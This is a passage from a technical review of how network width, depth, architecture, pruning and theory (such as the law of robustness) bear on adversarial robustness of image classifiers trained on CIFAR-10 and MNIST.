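(An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues has slightly different figures in most cells, by up to 0.6 points, but the same pattern.)

Zhang and colleagues had tuned the weight on a ResNet-18 and then used 6 for their WRN-34-10. According to this grid, 18 would have been 2.25 points better for a network of that width. Raising the weight from 6 to 18 gained 0.98 points at a widening factor of 5 but lost 0.79 at a widening factor of 1.

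This is because raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased perturbation stability by about 5 points at every width, but lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points in the narrowest network and only 2.7 in the widest. As expected from the capacity argument, a wide network can become more stable while losing less clean accuracy. It needs a larger weight for that advantage to improve its robust accuracy.

This also shows that the 2017 experiment, which did not account for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, greatly understated the benefit of width when it found a gap of 2.1 points between narrow and wide networks. At a weight of 21, the widest network beats the best narrow one by 8.1 points on robust accuracy and still has much higher clean accuracy, 81.74% compared with 73.78%.

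Nearly all of that benefit comes from the first increase in width, though. With each network at its best weight, raising the widening factor from 1 to 5 gained 7.60 points, and raising it from 5 to 10 gained 0.82. The first increase is a little over two doublings, but it still gained about four times as much per doubling. The second gain is even smaller when the networks are compared at nearly equal clean accuracy. The network with a widening factor of 5 has 82.77% clean and 55.34% robust accuracy at a weight of 9, and the one with a factor of 10 has 82.81% and 55.96% at a weight of 15.

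In the two grids, TRADES leads plain PGD training by 3.6 points of robust accuracy at a widening factor of 5 when both use their usual weights (6 for TRADES and 1 for plain PGD training). With a weight of 1.5, plain PGD training trails by only 0.3 points and has nearly the same clean accuracy as TRADES (84.35% and 84.44%). This agrees with what Gowal and colleagues found by enlarging the training perturbations.

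### Choosing the weight automatically

Trying six weights on a wide network takes six full training runs. Wu and colleagues proposed a shortcut, Width Adjusted Regularization, which rests on the assumption that the best *ratio* between the two terms of the loss is about the same at every width, even though the best weight is not. It works as follows:

1. Find the best weight for a very narrow network by trial and error. For a widening factor of 0.5 this was 6.
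2. When that network has finished training, divide its clean loss by its robust regularisation term. The result, $\zeta$, was 30.
3. Train the wide network with a weight that starts at zero and changes during training:

$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(\lambda_{t-1} + 0.1\,\big(\zeta - l_{\text{nat}}/l_{\text{rob}}\big),\ 0\Big).$$

Here $l_{\text{nat}}$ is the wide network's current clean loss and $l_{\text{rob}}$ is its current robust regularisation term. If these are 0.60 and 0.03, their ratio is 20, which is too low, so the weight goes up by 1. If the ratio were 35, the weight would go down by 0.5. Wide networks tend to have a lower clean loss and a higher regularisation term, so the rule raises their weight.

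On the WRN-34-10, the weight settled at 16.43, near the best value in the grid, and robust accuracy was 56.46%, matching the hand-tuned result to within chance. The shortcut took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the narrow network, compared with 192 for the six full runs. For widening factors of 1 and 5, the rule gave weights of 9.12 and 14.37, and accuracy again matched the best hand-tuned result.

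### The same networks under other attacks

Both grids use 20-step PGD, which is not reliable for measuring a gap as small as the one between widening factors of 5 and 10. Wu and colleagues also attacked some of their TRADES networks with other methods, including FAB and Square Attack, which are both part of AutoAttack.

| Attack | Factor 5, $\lambda = 6$ | Factor 10, $\lambda = 6$ | Factor 5, $\lambda = 12$ | Factor 10, $\lambda = 18$ |
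|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 54.50% | 54.23% | 55.56% | 56.29% |
| CW | 53.14% | 54.02% | 53.28% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 52.55% | 54.06% |
| Square Attack | 56.79% | 57.64% | 56.88% | 58.04% |

At a weight of 6, the wider network is behind under PGD but ahead by 0.6 to 0.9 points under the other three attacks. Even under PGD, it leads by 0.27 points if the step size is 0.003, which Zhang and colleagues had used, instead of 0.007. The claim that extra width can lower robustness at a fixed weight is therefore weak for TRADES. Retuning also looks less valuable under the other attacks. At a widening factor of 10, it gains 2.06 points under PGD, 1.38 under FAB and about half a point under CW and Square Attack.

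The interaction between width and weight appears under every attack in the table, in that the wider network always gains more from retuning. With both networks retuned, doubling the width from 5 to 10 adds 0.7 points under PGD and 1.2 to 1.5 under the other attacks. But each column describes a single trained network, so differences of this size partly reflect chance in training.

Wu and colleagues report only final results for AutoAttack. Their WRN-34-10 with an automatically chosen weight scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network with the same architecture. They also changed the learning-rate schedule, halving the rate after every epoch from the 75th on, so the weight may not explain all of the 1.65-point gain. With the extra images from Carmon and colleagues, their WRN-28-10 scored 60.02% and their WRN-28-20 scored 61.84%.

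That last gain, 1.82 points for doubling an already wide network, is larger than the one between widening factors of 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 alone. In Gowal and colleagues' grid of network sizes, the average gain was also larger with extra images (1.78 points) than without them (1.31). The point at which extra width stops helping may therefore depend on the number of training images.

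## Parameter count against architecture

In Gowal and colleagues' grid of network sizes, a deeper network was more robust than a wider one with almost the same number of parameters. The number of parameters may therefore matter less than where they are in the network. Alternatively, a large network may be useful only during training, in which case most of it could be removed afterwards.

A wide residual network has most of its parameters in its last group of blocks, or stage. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so each block has about four times as many parameters as one in the stage before. In a WRN-34-10, the last stage holds about 35 million of the network's 46 million parameters. But the image also shrinks from stage to stage, so all three stages do about the same amount of computation. Cutting the last stage therefore removes more parameters than cutting an earlier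 one, for about the same saving in computation.

### Cutting one stage at a time

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained 125 versions of the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. They used plain PGD training and tested with 20-step PGD. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points.

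The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached about 54% robust accuracy with 22 million parameters, while the standard network ranked 45th with about 52%. But the best network also had more blocks in the early stages than the standard one and, by a rough count, does 14% more computation per image.

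Width had a similar effect. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy until the widening factor reached 4, and going from 4 to 2 made little difference. Narrowing the last stage from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy, but narrowing it further to 2 lowered accuracy. Removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by 2 points compared with the standard network.

The resulting design keeps a widening factor of 10 in the first two stages and uses 4 in the last. It has 37% of the standard network's parameters but needs about 72% of its computation. Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested 25 networks that combined the best depths with the best widths, and none was more robust than this simpler design. They then scaled all three widths up and down together.

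| Widening factors by stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first fourfold increase in parameters gained 3.2 points, and the next sixteenfold increase gained only 1.3. The curve might be steeper with other training settings. These runs used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues also saw little benefit from extra width at that value.

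### Why the last stage might be different

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Suppose that the weights of layer $j$ are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and that the activation functions don't amplify changes. For a network of $n$ fully connected layers, the expected constant is then at most

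$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the number of units in layer $j$. Widening a layer increases its factor, and adding layers adds factors. So a larger network may react more strongly to a small change in the image, while a smaller one may be unable to fit the attacked images at all.

This bound doesn't explain why the last stage is special. The three stages have the same number of layers, and narrowing any of them by a given proportion shrinks the bound by about the same amount. The bound also treats $\sigma_j$ as independent of width, although common initialisation methods give wider layers smaller weights, which offsets much of the effect of width.

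Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD on trained networks to look for the largest change in output relative to the change in pixel values, averaged over test images. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second made the whole network less sensitive, but perturbation stability and clean accuracy didn't improve. Only narrowing the last stage made the whole network less sensitive and its predictions more stable. The researchers conjecture that this is because the last stage is closest to the output, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

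### Equal parameters, unequal computation

The equal-size comparison is between WRN-34-R, the largest redesigned network in the table, and a standard WRN-34-12 with 66 million parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R reached 50.03% accuracy against 49.18% with plain PGD training, and 53.46% against 51.83% with TRADES. With the 500,000 extra images of Carmon and colleagues, it reached 61.56% against 60.96%. These gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points are real improvements if they hold across repeated runs, but they are smaller than the gains from extra data.

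Differences between families of networks were larger, and parameter count was a poor guide to robustness across them. A DenseNet-121, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers in their group, reached 50.34% with plain PGD training and 7 million parameters. That beats the WRN-34-12, which has almost ten times as many parameters. VGG-11, an older design without shortcut connections, reached 39.84% with 9 million.

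But WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation per image as the WRN-34-12, because it is much wider in the early stages, where each parameter takes part in more computation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained both networks with TRADES, along with a standard WRN-46-14 that needs nearly as much computation as WRN-34-R. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R beat the WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points but the WRN-46-14 by only 0.60. About half of its lead disappears when the networks are matched by computation instead of parameter count.

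### Redesigning the whole network

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks to find a better design. They found that robust networks had less of their depth and width in the last stage. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks did better than shallow and wide ones, up to a point. Robust accuracy peaked when the total number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and widening factors was about 0.7, and it fell quickly above that.

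Their smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. A WRN-28-10 needs about the same computation but is much shallower and wider. Even with ordinary blocks, a network with the new proportions was more robust than a WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters.

They also changed the block. In a network with about 267 million parameters, the new block raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%, with almost no change in parameters or computation. More than half of that gain came from splitting each convolution into smaller ones that pass their results to each other. The family of networks that combines the new blocks and proportions is called RobustResNet. The next table compares it with standard networks after TRADES training on CIFAR-10 alone. Each figure is averaged over three runs, and computation is in billions of operations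 per image.

| Network | Parameters | Computation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 | 84.93% | 51.97% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 | 85.80% | 55.49% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 | 85.22% | 52.63% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 million | 19.9 | 86.79% | 55.84% |
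| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% |

At roughly equal computation, the new design gains 2.8 to 3.5 points over the standard one with a little over half the parameters. Making the standard network seven times larger gains only 1.1 points. The largest network of the new design still beats the smallest by 1.9 points, but the smallest beats the largest standard network by 1.6.

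The new design's advantage shrinks with better training. With weight averaging, stronger augmentation and longer runs, but no extra images, RobustResNet-A4 scored 61.10%. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 60.07% with a WRN-70-16, so the lead fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. With 500,000 extra images, RobustResNet-A1 scored 63.70%, 0.9 points above the WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues. These comparisons are less exact because different groups trained the networks in each pair.

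### Architecture with and without generated images

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, developed their design on ImageNet before testing it on CIFAR-10. They divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged the results over all stages except the last. This average ratio was between 7.5 and 13.5 in the most robust networks. A WRN-28-10 has 160 and 320 channels in its first two stages and four blocks in each, so its ratio is 60. This rule therefore also favours deeper and narrower networks.

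Their redesign also changes how the network first shrinks the image, replaces ReLU with SiLU, and adds squeeze-and-excitation units, which rescale each channel using information from the whole image. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the redesign raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a 26-million-parameter ResNet-50 from 34.96% to 44.14%. A standard wide network with 127 million parameters scored 42.00%.

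The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for standard and redesigned networks with about the same number of parameters.

| Network size | Training | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, plain PGD | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | Plus 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
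| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, plain PGD | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | Plus 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | Plus 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The gain of 3.45 points in the third row is probably too high. Wang and colleagues had already trained a standard WRN-28-10 with a million generated images and the same batch size and number of epochs, and it reached 63.35%. Compared with that network, the redesign gains 1.8 points. The same correction reduces the gain for the WRN-70-16 with a million images from 1.3 points to 0.8.

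Switching from plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 to the recipe with 50 million generated images raises the standard WRN-70-16's accuracy by 20.5 points, though the recipe also changes the loss and the length of training, so the images don't account for the whole gain. The redesign then adds only 0.38 points, which could partly be chance.

The two sets of design rules also conflict. WRN-34-R has a ratio of 96 by Peng and colleagues' measure, which is further outside their recommended range than WRN-34-12's ratio of about 58. Yet WRN-34-R is more robust, possibly because it does twice as much computation. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation units lowered PGD accuracy by 0.6 points, and they had to add a shortcut around the units to get a benefit. Peng and colleagues found a small gain from the ordinary version at the same setting, on a smaller network. Both groups agree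 that depth early in the network is useful, but their other rules may depend on the rest of the network and on the training recipe.

### Vision transformers

These designs are all convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and every layer can combine information from any of the patches. Transformers had done poorly in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier one with 86 million parameters that reached only 50.03% accuracy under AutoAttack.

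In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that transformers had simply lacked data. They used patches of 2 by 2 pixels and trained with the 50 million images generated by Wang and colleagues. ViT-B/2 is the smaller version of their network and ViT-L/2 is the larger. All the networks in the table were trained with the same generated images and batch size.

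| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

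(The paper also gives the last figure as 74.97%.)

At 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer beats the standard WRN-70-16 by 0.6 points of robust accuracy and 1.1 points of clean accuracy, with less than a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need 267 million parameters to reach 71% robust accuracy.

The transformers were trained with the Lion optimiser because SGD worked badly for them. To check whether Lion explained the gain, Wu, Song and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 with it, which reached 67.42%, almost the same as the 67.31% that Wang and colleagues got with SGD. The TRADES weight also differed. ViT-B/2 did best at a weight of 3. At 5, the weight Wang and colleagues preferred, it reached 70.98%, which cuts its lead to 0.3 points. At equal epochs, ViT-B/2 therefore has only a slight advantage in robust accuracy,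 though its advantage in clean accuracy is clearer.

The transformer's larger lead of 4.3 points comes from a run five times as long. A better comparison is a WRN-94-16 that another group trained for the same 10,000 epochs on higher-quality generated images. It reached 73.71%, 1.2 points below the transformer.

Training data mattered much more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. After 1,000 epochs without generated images, ViT-B/2 had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training data, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because Wu, Song and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint, and early stopping would probably have helped the network trained only on CIFAR-10.

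The larger transformer's extra parameters also brought little gain for the training time they added. On the same hardware, ViT-L/2 trained 3.25 times more slowly than ViT-B/2. Its 2,000 epochs therefore took slightly longer than 6,000 epochs of ViT-B/2, which still scored 0.35 points higher. ViT-L/2 took a clear lead only when it was trained for much longer.

### Pruning a large robust network

Researchers can also train a large network and then remove most of its parameters. If the resulting small network is more robust than one of the same size trained from scratch, a network of that size can represent a robust classifier, and the extra capacity was needed only to find it during training.

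Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, combined pruning with PGD adversarial training. Their method keeps an ordinary copy of the weights and a sparse one, and repeats three steps:

1. Update the ordinary copy on PGD examples, with a penalty for differing from the sparse copy.
2. Rebuild the sparse copy from the ordinary one, keeping only the largest weights (or whole filters) up to a fixed number in each layer and setting the rest to zero.
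3. Record the difference that remains between the copies, so that the next update pushes harder to remove it.

The clearest result is on MNIST. A small network trained on clean images reached 98.25% clean accuracy. With PGD training, its accuracy was 11.35% both with and without an attack. Exactly 11.35% of MNIST's test digits are ones, so the network had apparently learned to predict "1" every time, much like the smallest networks in the 2017 experiments. But when Ye and colleagues pruned a network four times as wide to the same small size, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy.

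So the small MNIST network could represent a robust classifier, but PGD training from scratch didn't produce one. Training still failed when the small network started with some of the large network's *initial* weights. The additional weights are apparently needed during training. These results weaken the 2017 argument that small networks fail because no choice of their weights would make them robust.

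Ye and colleagues report the same advantage for pruning on CIFAR-10, but small networks don't collapse there in the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues' smallest network, with only 1.07 million parameters, reached 50.90% accuracy under 20-step PGD when trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 dispute is therefore about the last few points of robust accuracy, which are harder to attribute to a failed search.

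*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) prunes a network by giving each weight an importance score and using adversarial training to help decide which weights to keep. The AutoAttack leaderboard lists its WRN-28-10 at 57.14% robust accuracy, compared with 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' unpruned network, which had the same architecture and also used extra images. Another unpruned WRN-28-10, trained with MART and extra images, reached 56.29%. Pruning therefore appears to reduce robustness about as much as a change of training method can, although the leaderboard doesn't list the share of weights removed.

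*HYDRA* also reports highly robust sub-networks inside networks that were not robust. Removing weights can't add capacity, because the full network could represent the same function by setting those weights to zero. The full network therefore had enough capacity to be as robust as the sub-network, but its training did not produce such a solution.

Some pruning works less well. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) removes whole structures from each layer of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, then trains what is left. Robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the final training used adversarial examples. An earlier paper, *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), cites evidence that moderate pruning can increase robustness but that keeping under 5% of the weights can reduce it. Ye and colleagues note, however,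 that earlier studies of sparsity and robustness didn't use adversarial training, so those results may not carry over to adversarially trained networks.

A robust pruned network shows that a robust classifier of that size exists, but a pruned network that isn't robust may be too small or may have lost the wrong weights. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that part of a large network's capacity serves only to find a robust classifier. They don't show how small a network could match the best large ones. Parameter counts can also make a pruned network look smaller than it is in practice. Ye and colleagues preserved accuracy best by removing individual weights instead of whole filters. This method leaves the wide layers in place, with many of their weights set to zero. A narrow network with the same number of non-zero weights has far fewer possible connections.

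### Teaching a small network

With distillation, a small network keeps its architecture but learns from the soft labels of a large robust network. If it becomes more robust than it would with ordinary labels, its size can't have been the only limit on its robustness.

But such a gain wouldn't show that the teacher had to be large. Soft labels can also reduce robust overfitting, so a small network might benefit just as much from a teacher of its own size. To measure what the teacher's capacity adds, an experiment would need to train the same student with a small teacher and a large one, and stop every run at its peak robust accuracy.

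## What theorems say about size and robustness

Several theorems give minimum sizes for robust networks, which pruning experiments do not establish. The best known, the law of robustness, is about how steep a function must be to fit noisy labels.

### Steepness and attacks

The usual measure of steepness is again the Lipschitz constant, here with the Euclidean distance between inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}.$$

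Suppose a two-class network classifies images by the sign of its score, and a correctly classified image has a score of +1. If the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attacker who moves the image a distance $r$ lowers the score by at most $Lr$, so the classification can't change unless $r$ is at least $1/L$.

A small Lipschitz constant is therefore sufficient for robustness on images with a clear score, but it isn't necessary. A function can be very steep where there are no images, or climb from 5 to 10 without changing its answer, and either can make the constant large. Multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies the constant by 10 but changes no decision, so the constant is meaningful only when the output's scale is fixed.

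### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, fix the scale by using labels between −1 and 1 and measuring the squared error. They consider $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. They assume the following:

- The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the data distribution perfectly could not predict them exactly, and the remaining variance, averaged over inputs, is $\sigma^2 > 0$.
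- The parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. This means that for some constant $c$, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

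A smooth function of many variables is almost constant over most of the data. With $d=3{,}072$ and $c=L=1$, its value differs from its average by 0.1 or more less than once in two million draws. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube behave this way if they are scaled to a size of about 1, but it is unknown whether photographs do.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$ satisfies

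$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about $nd$, or $d$ times as many.

The bound holds for every function in the family, however training chose the weights, so distillation cannot avoid it. For a pruned network, the relevant parameter count is roughly the number of non-zero weights times a logarithm of the original size. In networks with $D$ layers, the general bound weakens to $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, but the factor $D$ almost disappears if the product of the layers' weight norms stays moderate. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth provides the advantage over width that the weaker bound seems to allow.

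### The counting argument

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the function has to fit them exactly.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, it can't be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another. One of the two values has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. About half of the $n$ labels require the rare value. The examples are independent, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
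3. Now take a family of $N$ such functions. The chance that at least one fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. This chance is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A fit therefore requires $L$ to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.
5. A family with $p$ continuous parameters is infinite, but rounding each parameter finely enough changes the functions very little. With 1,000 possible values per parameter, $\log N$ is $6.9p$. In general it is $p$ times a logarithm, which gives the law.

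For well-separated inputs, the law is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right sign around each training point, which takes $n(d+1)$ parameters to store the points and their labels. The resulting function fits all the training data with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but it does not generalize, because it returns zero away from the training points.

Having $nd$ parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit in every architecture, either. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which remain non-robust however many parameters they have.

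Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) first proposed the law for networks with one hidden layer, in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They conjectured that if such a network has $k$ neurons and fits $n$ random labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Since $k$ neurons have about $kd$ parameters, this is the same trade-off. A smooth fit would need about $n$ neurons, while fitting the labels at all takes only about $n/d$. They proved special cases, such as when $n$ is close to $d$.

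The 2021 law limits the size of the weights, so it doesn't fully settle the conjecture, which allows weights of any size. Some limit is unavoidable in general, because a single parameter with unlimited range could serve as an index into a list of all smooth functions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer need no such limit, though the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function, and creases along different planes can't cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore can't have a crease sharper than $2L$, however large the network's weights are. For smooth activation functions, the conjecture is still open at most widths.

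### The arithmetic for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

| Network | Parameters $p$ | $nd/p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| WRN-34-20 | 186 million | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The law doesn't support the conclusion that the WRN-28-10 is too small to be robust and the other two are large enough.

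To begin with, it leaves out the constants. Peter proved a version with explicit ones, in which the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}}$$

and $Q$ is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters. Even with $\eta=c=1$, this guarantees only that a WRN-28-10 that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant above 0.002. But any function that gives scores of +1 and −1 to two images at distance 1 already has a constant of at least 2. Peter did not try to optimise the numbers, so the true bound may be much stronger, but nobody can read a threshold from the proven one.

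The size of the attack also matters. Suppose we shrink the images so that opposite corners of the box of possible pixel values are 1 apart, as in the theorem's cube example. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 then moves an image by 8/255, or about 0.031. A score of 1 stays positive after this change if the Lipschitz constant is below about 32. If the hidden constants were all 1, the law would allow such a function for any network with more than about 150,000 parameters. This conversion is rough, but it is consistent with the 2017 experiment, in which about 46 million parameters were enough to fit the PGD-perturbed training images.

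The right value of $d$ is also unclear. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, $nd$ would be 2 million, which all three networks exceed many times over. But Bubeck and Sellke warn that data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, so such estimates may not be the relevant ones.

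If photographs don't satisfy isoperimetry at all, the factor $d$ may not apply. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded data. For the WRN-28-10, this is about 0.04 before constants.

Finally, the law applies only when labels are noisy, and CIFAR-10's labels are mostly unambiguous. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters could give the correct answers, so no general lower bound on size would hold. Peter's explicit version requires $n\eta^2$ to be at least $4{,}096\log(16/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 50,000 images, $\eta$ must be at least 0.48, and the noise variance must be at least $\eta$. In a two-class problem, that much noise means flipping nearly one label in seven.

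The law also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and regard the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. Those experiments measured neither label noise nor Lipschitz constants, so this reading is generous. But not fitting the noise may help explain why the law is no obstacle to training on generated images. With 50 million images, $nd$ is about 154 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any network in this dispute, but networks fit such large sets less closely.

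### The comparison with MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the 2017 capacity results on MNIST, a comparison they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at about 3 million.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so the literal value of $nd$ is 47 million, much too high. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 million and 10 million parameters. That is closer to the observed range than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which predicts about 60,000.

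The match is loose, since the assumed dimension can vary tenfold. The law also relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on test images under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Bubeck and Sellke point out both mismatches and call the link between these quantities an open problem. Ye and colleagues could also prune a network to a size at which PGD training from scratch collapsed, so the jump in the 2017 results may mark the size at which training starts to work, which can be larger than the smallest size at which a robust network exists.

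Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to suggest that a robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robust networks of the time. That estimate is subject to all the uncertainties of the MNIST comparison.

### Simple classifiers that fail under attack

Other theorems concern whether a classifier of limited complexity can be robust on new images at all. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran constructed tasks that show two ways such a classifier may fail to be robust.

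In the first task, each number in an example equals the label, +1 or −1, with a probability of 51%, and its opposite otherwise. The sum of 10,000 such numbers averages about 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change each number by 1/2 can shift the sum by 5,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable in this way. Rounding the numbers first removes the attack, as in the similar task of Schmidt and colleagues, so a robust classifier for this task is only slightly more complex than a linear one.

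In the second, the first number indicates the answer, but the signal is so weak that the attacker can erase it. The answer is also a function of the remaining numbers, but one that takes exponential time to compute. A classifier that doesn't need to be robust can read the first number, while a robust one has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is only too hard for networks of a given size.

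Nakkiran also proved that, on the first task, linear classifiers in a certain subset have high error under attack if their clean error is low, even though the classifier that rounds has low error in both cases. A conflict between clean and robust accuracy can thus come from the limits of the classifier and not from the data. This fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that wide networks lost less clean accuracy than narrow ones when the penalty on unstable predictions was raised.

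### An exponential gap between training and test images

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed to classify perturbed training images with the size needed to classify perturbed new images. It assumes two classes that are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

Their results have the same form as Li and Li's later ones: $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for training images, but the size required for new images can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a plane separates the classes.

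The proof places one data point at each position of a grid. For an attack limit of 8/255, the grid can have 15 positions along every axis except the last. The points are divided between two classes in an arbitrary pattern, and the last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. Without an attack, a classifier needs only the last coordinate to tell the classes apart. An attacker can move any point's last coordinate to the other side of 1/2, so a robust classifier must ignore that coordinate and reproduce the pattern from the grid positions alone. There are $15^{d-1}$ positions, and no network of moderate size can reproduce every possible pattern on them.

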